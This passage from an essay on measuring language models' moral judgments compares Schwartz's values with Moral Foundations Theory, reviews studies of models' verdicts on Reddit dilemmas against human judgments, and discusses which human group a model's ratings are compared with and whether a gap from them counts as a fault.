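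The choice between Schwartz's values and Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) may hardly matter for improving a model's verdicts. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) wrote prompts that paired a value system with an ethical theory and tested them on two fairly small models. Schwartz's values with care ethics gave the best average accuracy over four datasets, at 62.73%. MFT with deontology reached 62.33%, a negligible difference given standard deviations of 6 to 7 points.

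They then compared prompts across 12 models. The Schwartz prompt raised accuracy by 3.7 points over asking only for a verdict, but asking for reasons first raised it by 3.6. Telling models to reason from first principles, without any list of values, raised it by 7.3.

Researchers can also build the list from the reasons people give. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, derived a classification of violations from data and tested it against one inspired by MFT. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did something similar in a study of language models.

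The researchers used a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because models have probably seen the forum in training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared how often the models and the people found the behaviour acceptable.

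Pooling the models' answers worked best but was still off by 22 percentage points on average. The models did well when people mostly agreed, but often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable", when people were split.

Russo and colleagues then extracted the values mentioned in people's and models' reasons and grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Loyalty was in neither top ten. A model that mentions autonomy so often might excuse the employee because he is free to say what he likes, and neither a loyalty score nor a harm rating would show that reason.

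To narrow the gap, the researchers gave models a different set of values each time, drawn from those that people tend to cite on the topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. They also tried the method with six moral foundations instead of the 60 values, once by having GPT-4 assign each value to a foundation and once by counting words from the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. Neither version did better than the existing methods.

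This is good evidence against using the foundations to predict how a crowd will divide over an everyday dilemma. It is weaker evidence against MFT, because 60 categories can carry more information than six, and the researchers built the 60 from reasons given for these same dilemmas. Some of the gain may come from variety alone, since a model that gets different instructions each time is less likely to repeat one verdict. Random sets of values would have been a useful comparison.

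The study doesn't test TDM either. People who cite 60 different values may still see harm whenever someone violates one of them. A longer list of values can suggest more reasons for a model's low rating, but it doesn't show whether those reasons depend on perceived harm.

### Which people to compare a model with

The rating of 2.0 for the employee's joke came from about thirty Americans, none of them over 40. If their individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the average would be about 0.4 points either way. So the model's rating of 1 probably differs from the average for people like them, but it isn't obvious that they are the right people to compare the model with.

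Psychologists interpret a person's score by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, which Ye and colleagues describe as a representative sample. It isn't clear whom a language model's norm group should represent. The group could represent the model's users, everyone its answers affect, or the population of the country where a company deploys it. Managers might judge the employee's joke more harshly than junior staff would. Kirgis recognises the problem and recommends combining several human samples.

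The choice of theory matters more for some items than for others. The title of the Iranian study describes Iranians' and Americans' judgments of everyday dilemmas as mostly similar, though 25 university-educated hospital employees can't represent Iran. Political differences may also be smaller for concrete acts than for principles. Blumenau and Lauderdale had British and American respondents compare pairs of violations, and argue that liberals and conservatives can endorse different principles without having fundamentally different intuitions. But people are often loyal to a particular country or community, which is why Polish researchers had to rewrite the ambassador item.

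Any average also hides disagreement. A rating of 2.0 could mean that almost everyone found the joke somewhat wrong, or that half found it fine and half found it outrageous. In the second case, a model that answers 2 matches neither group. Comparing the whole spread of answers, as Russo and colleagues did, avoids this problem. However, their answers came from Reddit users who choose to judge strangers. Most users also ask a model only once, so they see one answer rather than the spread.

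### Why a gap is not yet a fault

Kirgis writes that most models "overvalue" liberal foundations and "undervalue" conservative ones relative to his human baseline. These words are accurate if they mean only that the models' ratings are higher or lower than people's, but readers can easily take them to mean that the models are wrong. He is more careful in his conclusion, where he asks what we want models' moral foundations to be and whether matching a human baseline is the goal at all.

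Neither theory can answer that, because both only describe how people judge. People may be mistaken in thinking the employee harmed his colleagues, and an evolved hatred of traitors doesn't show that he did anything seriously wrong.

The problem is clearer in another MFV item, which describes a gay man in a gay bar who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. The raters gave it an average of 2.6, well above their rating for the employee's joke. Some may have objected to the bargain and others to his being gay. A model that rates the act 1 is further from the average than one that rates it 2.5, but that alone seems a poor reason to call it defective.

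A developer needs an ethical or political argument for treating the average of people's judgments as a target. One argument is that a few companies shouldn't impose their moral views on everybody, so they should follow the public's. That is a serious reason to care about human judgments, but it supports asking people how AI should behave, not asking them to rate a joke. Another argument is that many people's judgments together are more reliable than a developer's. This is plausible when people judge independently and know the facts, but less so when they share a prejudice.

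What the model is used for matters too. If a public relations firm uses it to predict how people will react to the joke, a rating of 1 is an error. If an employee asks whether he should apologise, the answer should reflect that many people would mind, but it can also include that he did little damage. If the company uses the model to negotiate with competitors, its legitimate interest in confidentiality is a good reason under either theory to stop the model from joking about the company's finances, even if the average person wouldn't care.

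### The best case for each kind of tool

Vignettes sorted by moral foundation are best for finding where a model's judgments differ from people's. They reveal errors that would cancel out in a single wrongness score. A label such as loyalty is useful even if the theory of dyadic morality (TDM) is true, because the developer only needs a sensible way to sort the acts.

Harm ratings are better for explaining a difference once someone has found it. They could show, for example, that most people name the employee's colleagues as victims while the model names nobody, which a loyalty score can't show. Asking about harm also works for acts that no questionnaire anticipated, such as using a dead colleague's cloned voice to entertain guests at an office party.

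A developer who only needs to know how the public will react can use a single wrongness rating and ignore the dispute. Models' MFQ answers matched their advice poorly, so the questionnaire mainly suits researchers who want a model to imitate survey respondents, since they can compare its answers with those of many people. Measurements of internal activity would be most useful when researchers have reason to distrust a model's answers, for example if the model has seen the vignettes in training.

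For a model that gives advice, the method with the strongest case is to study the reasons the model writes, using a long list of values taken from what people say. This method can find reasons that neither theory would lead a researcher to ask about. A model may excuse the employee's joke because it was harmless, because it was true or because he has a right to say it, and a developer should know which before changing the model.
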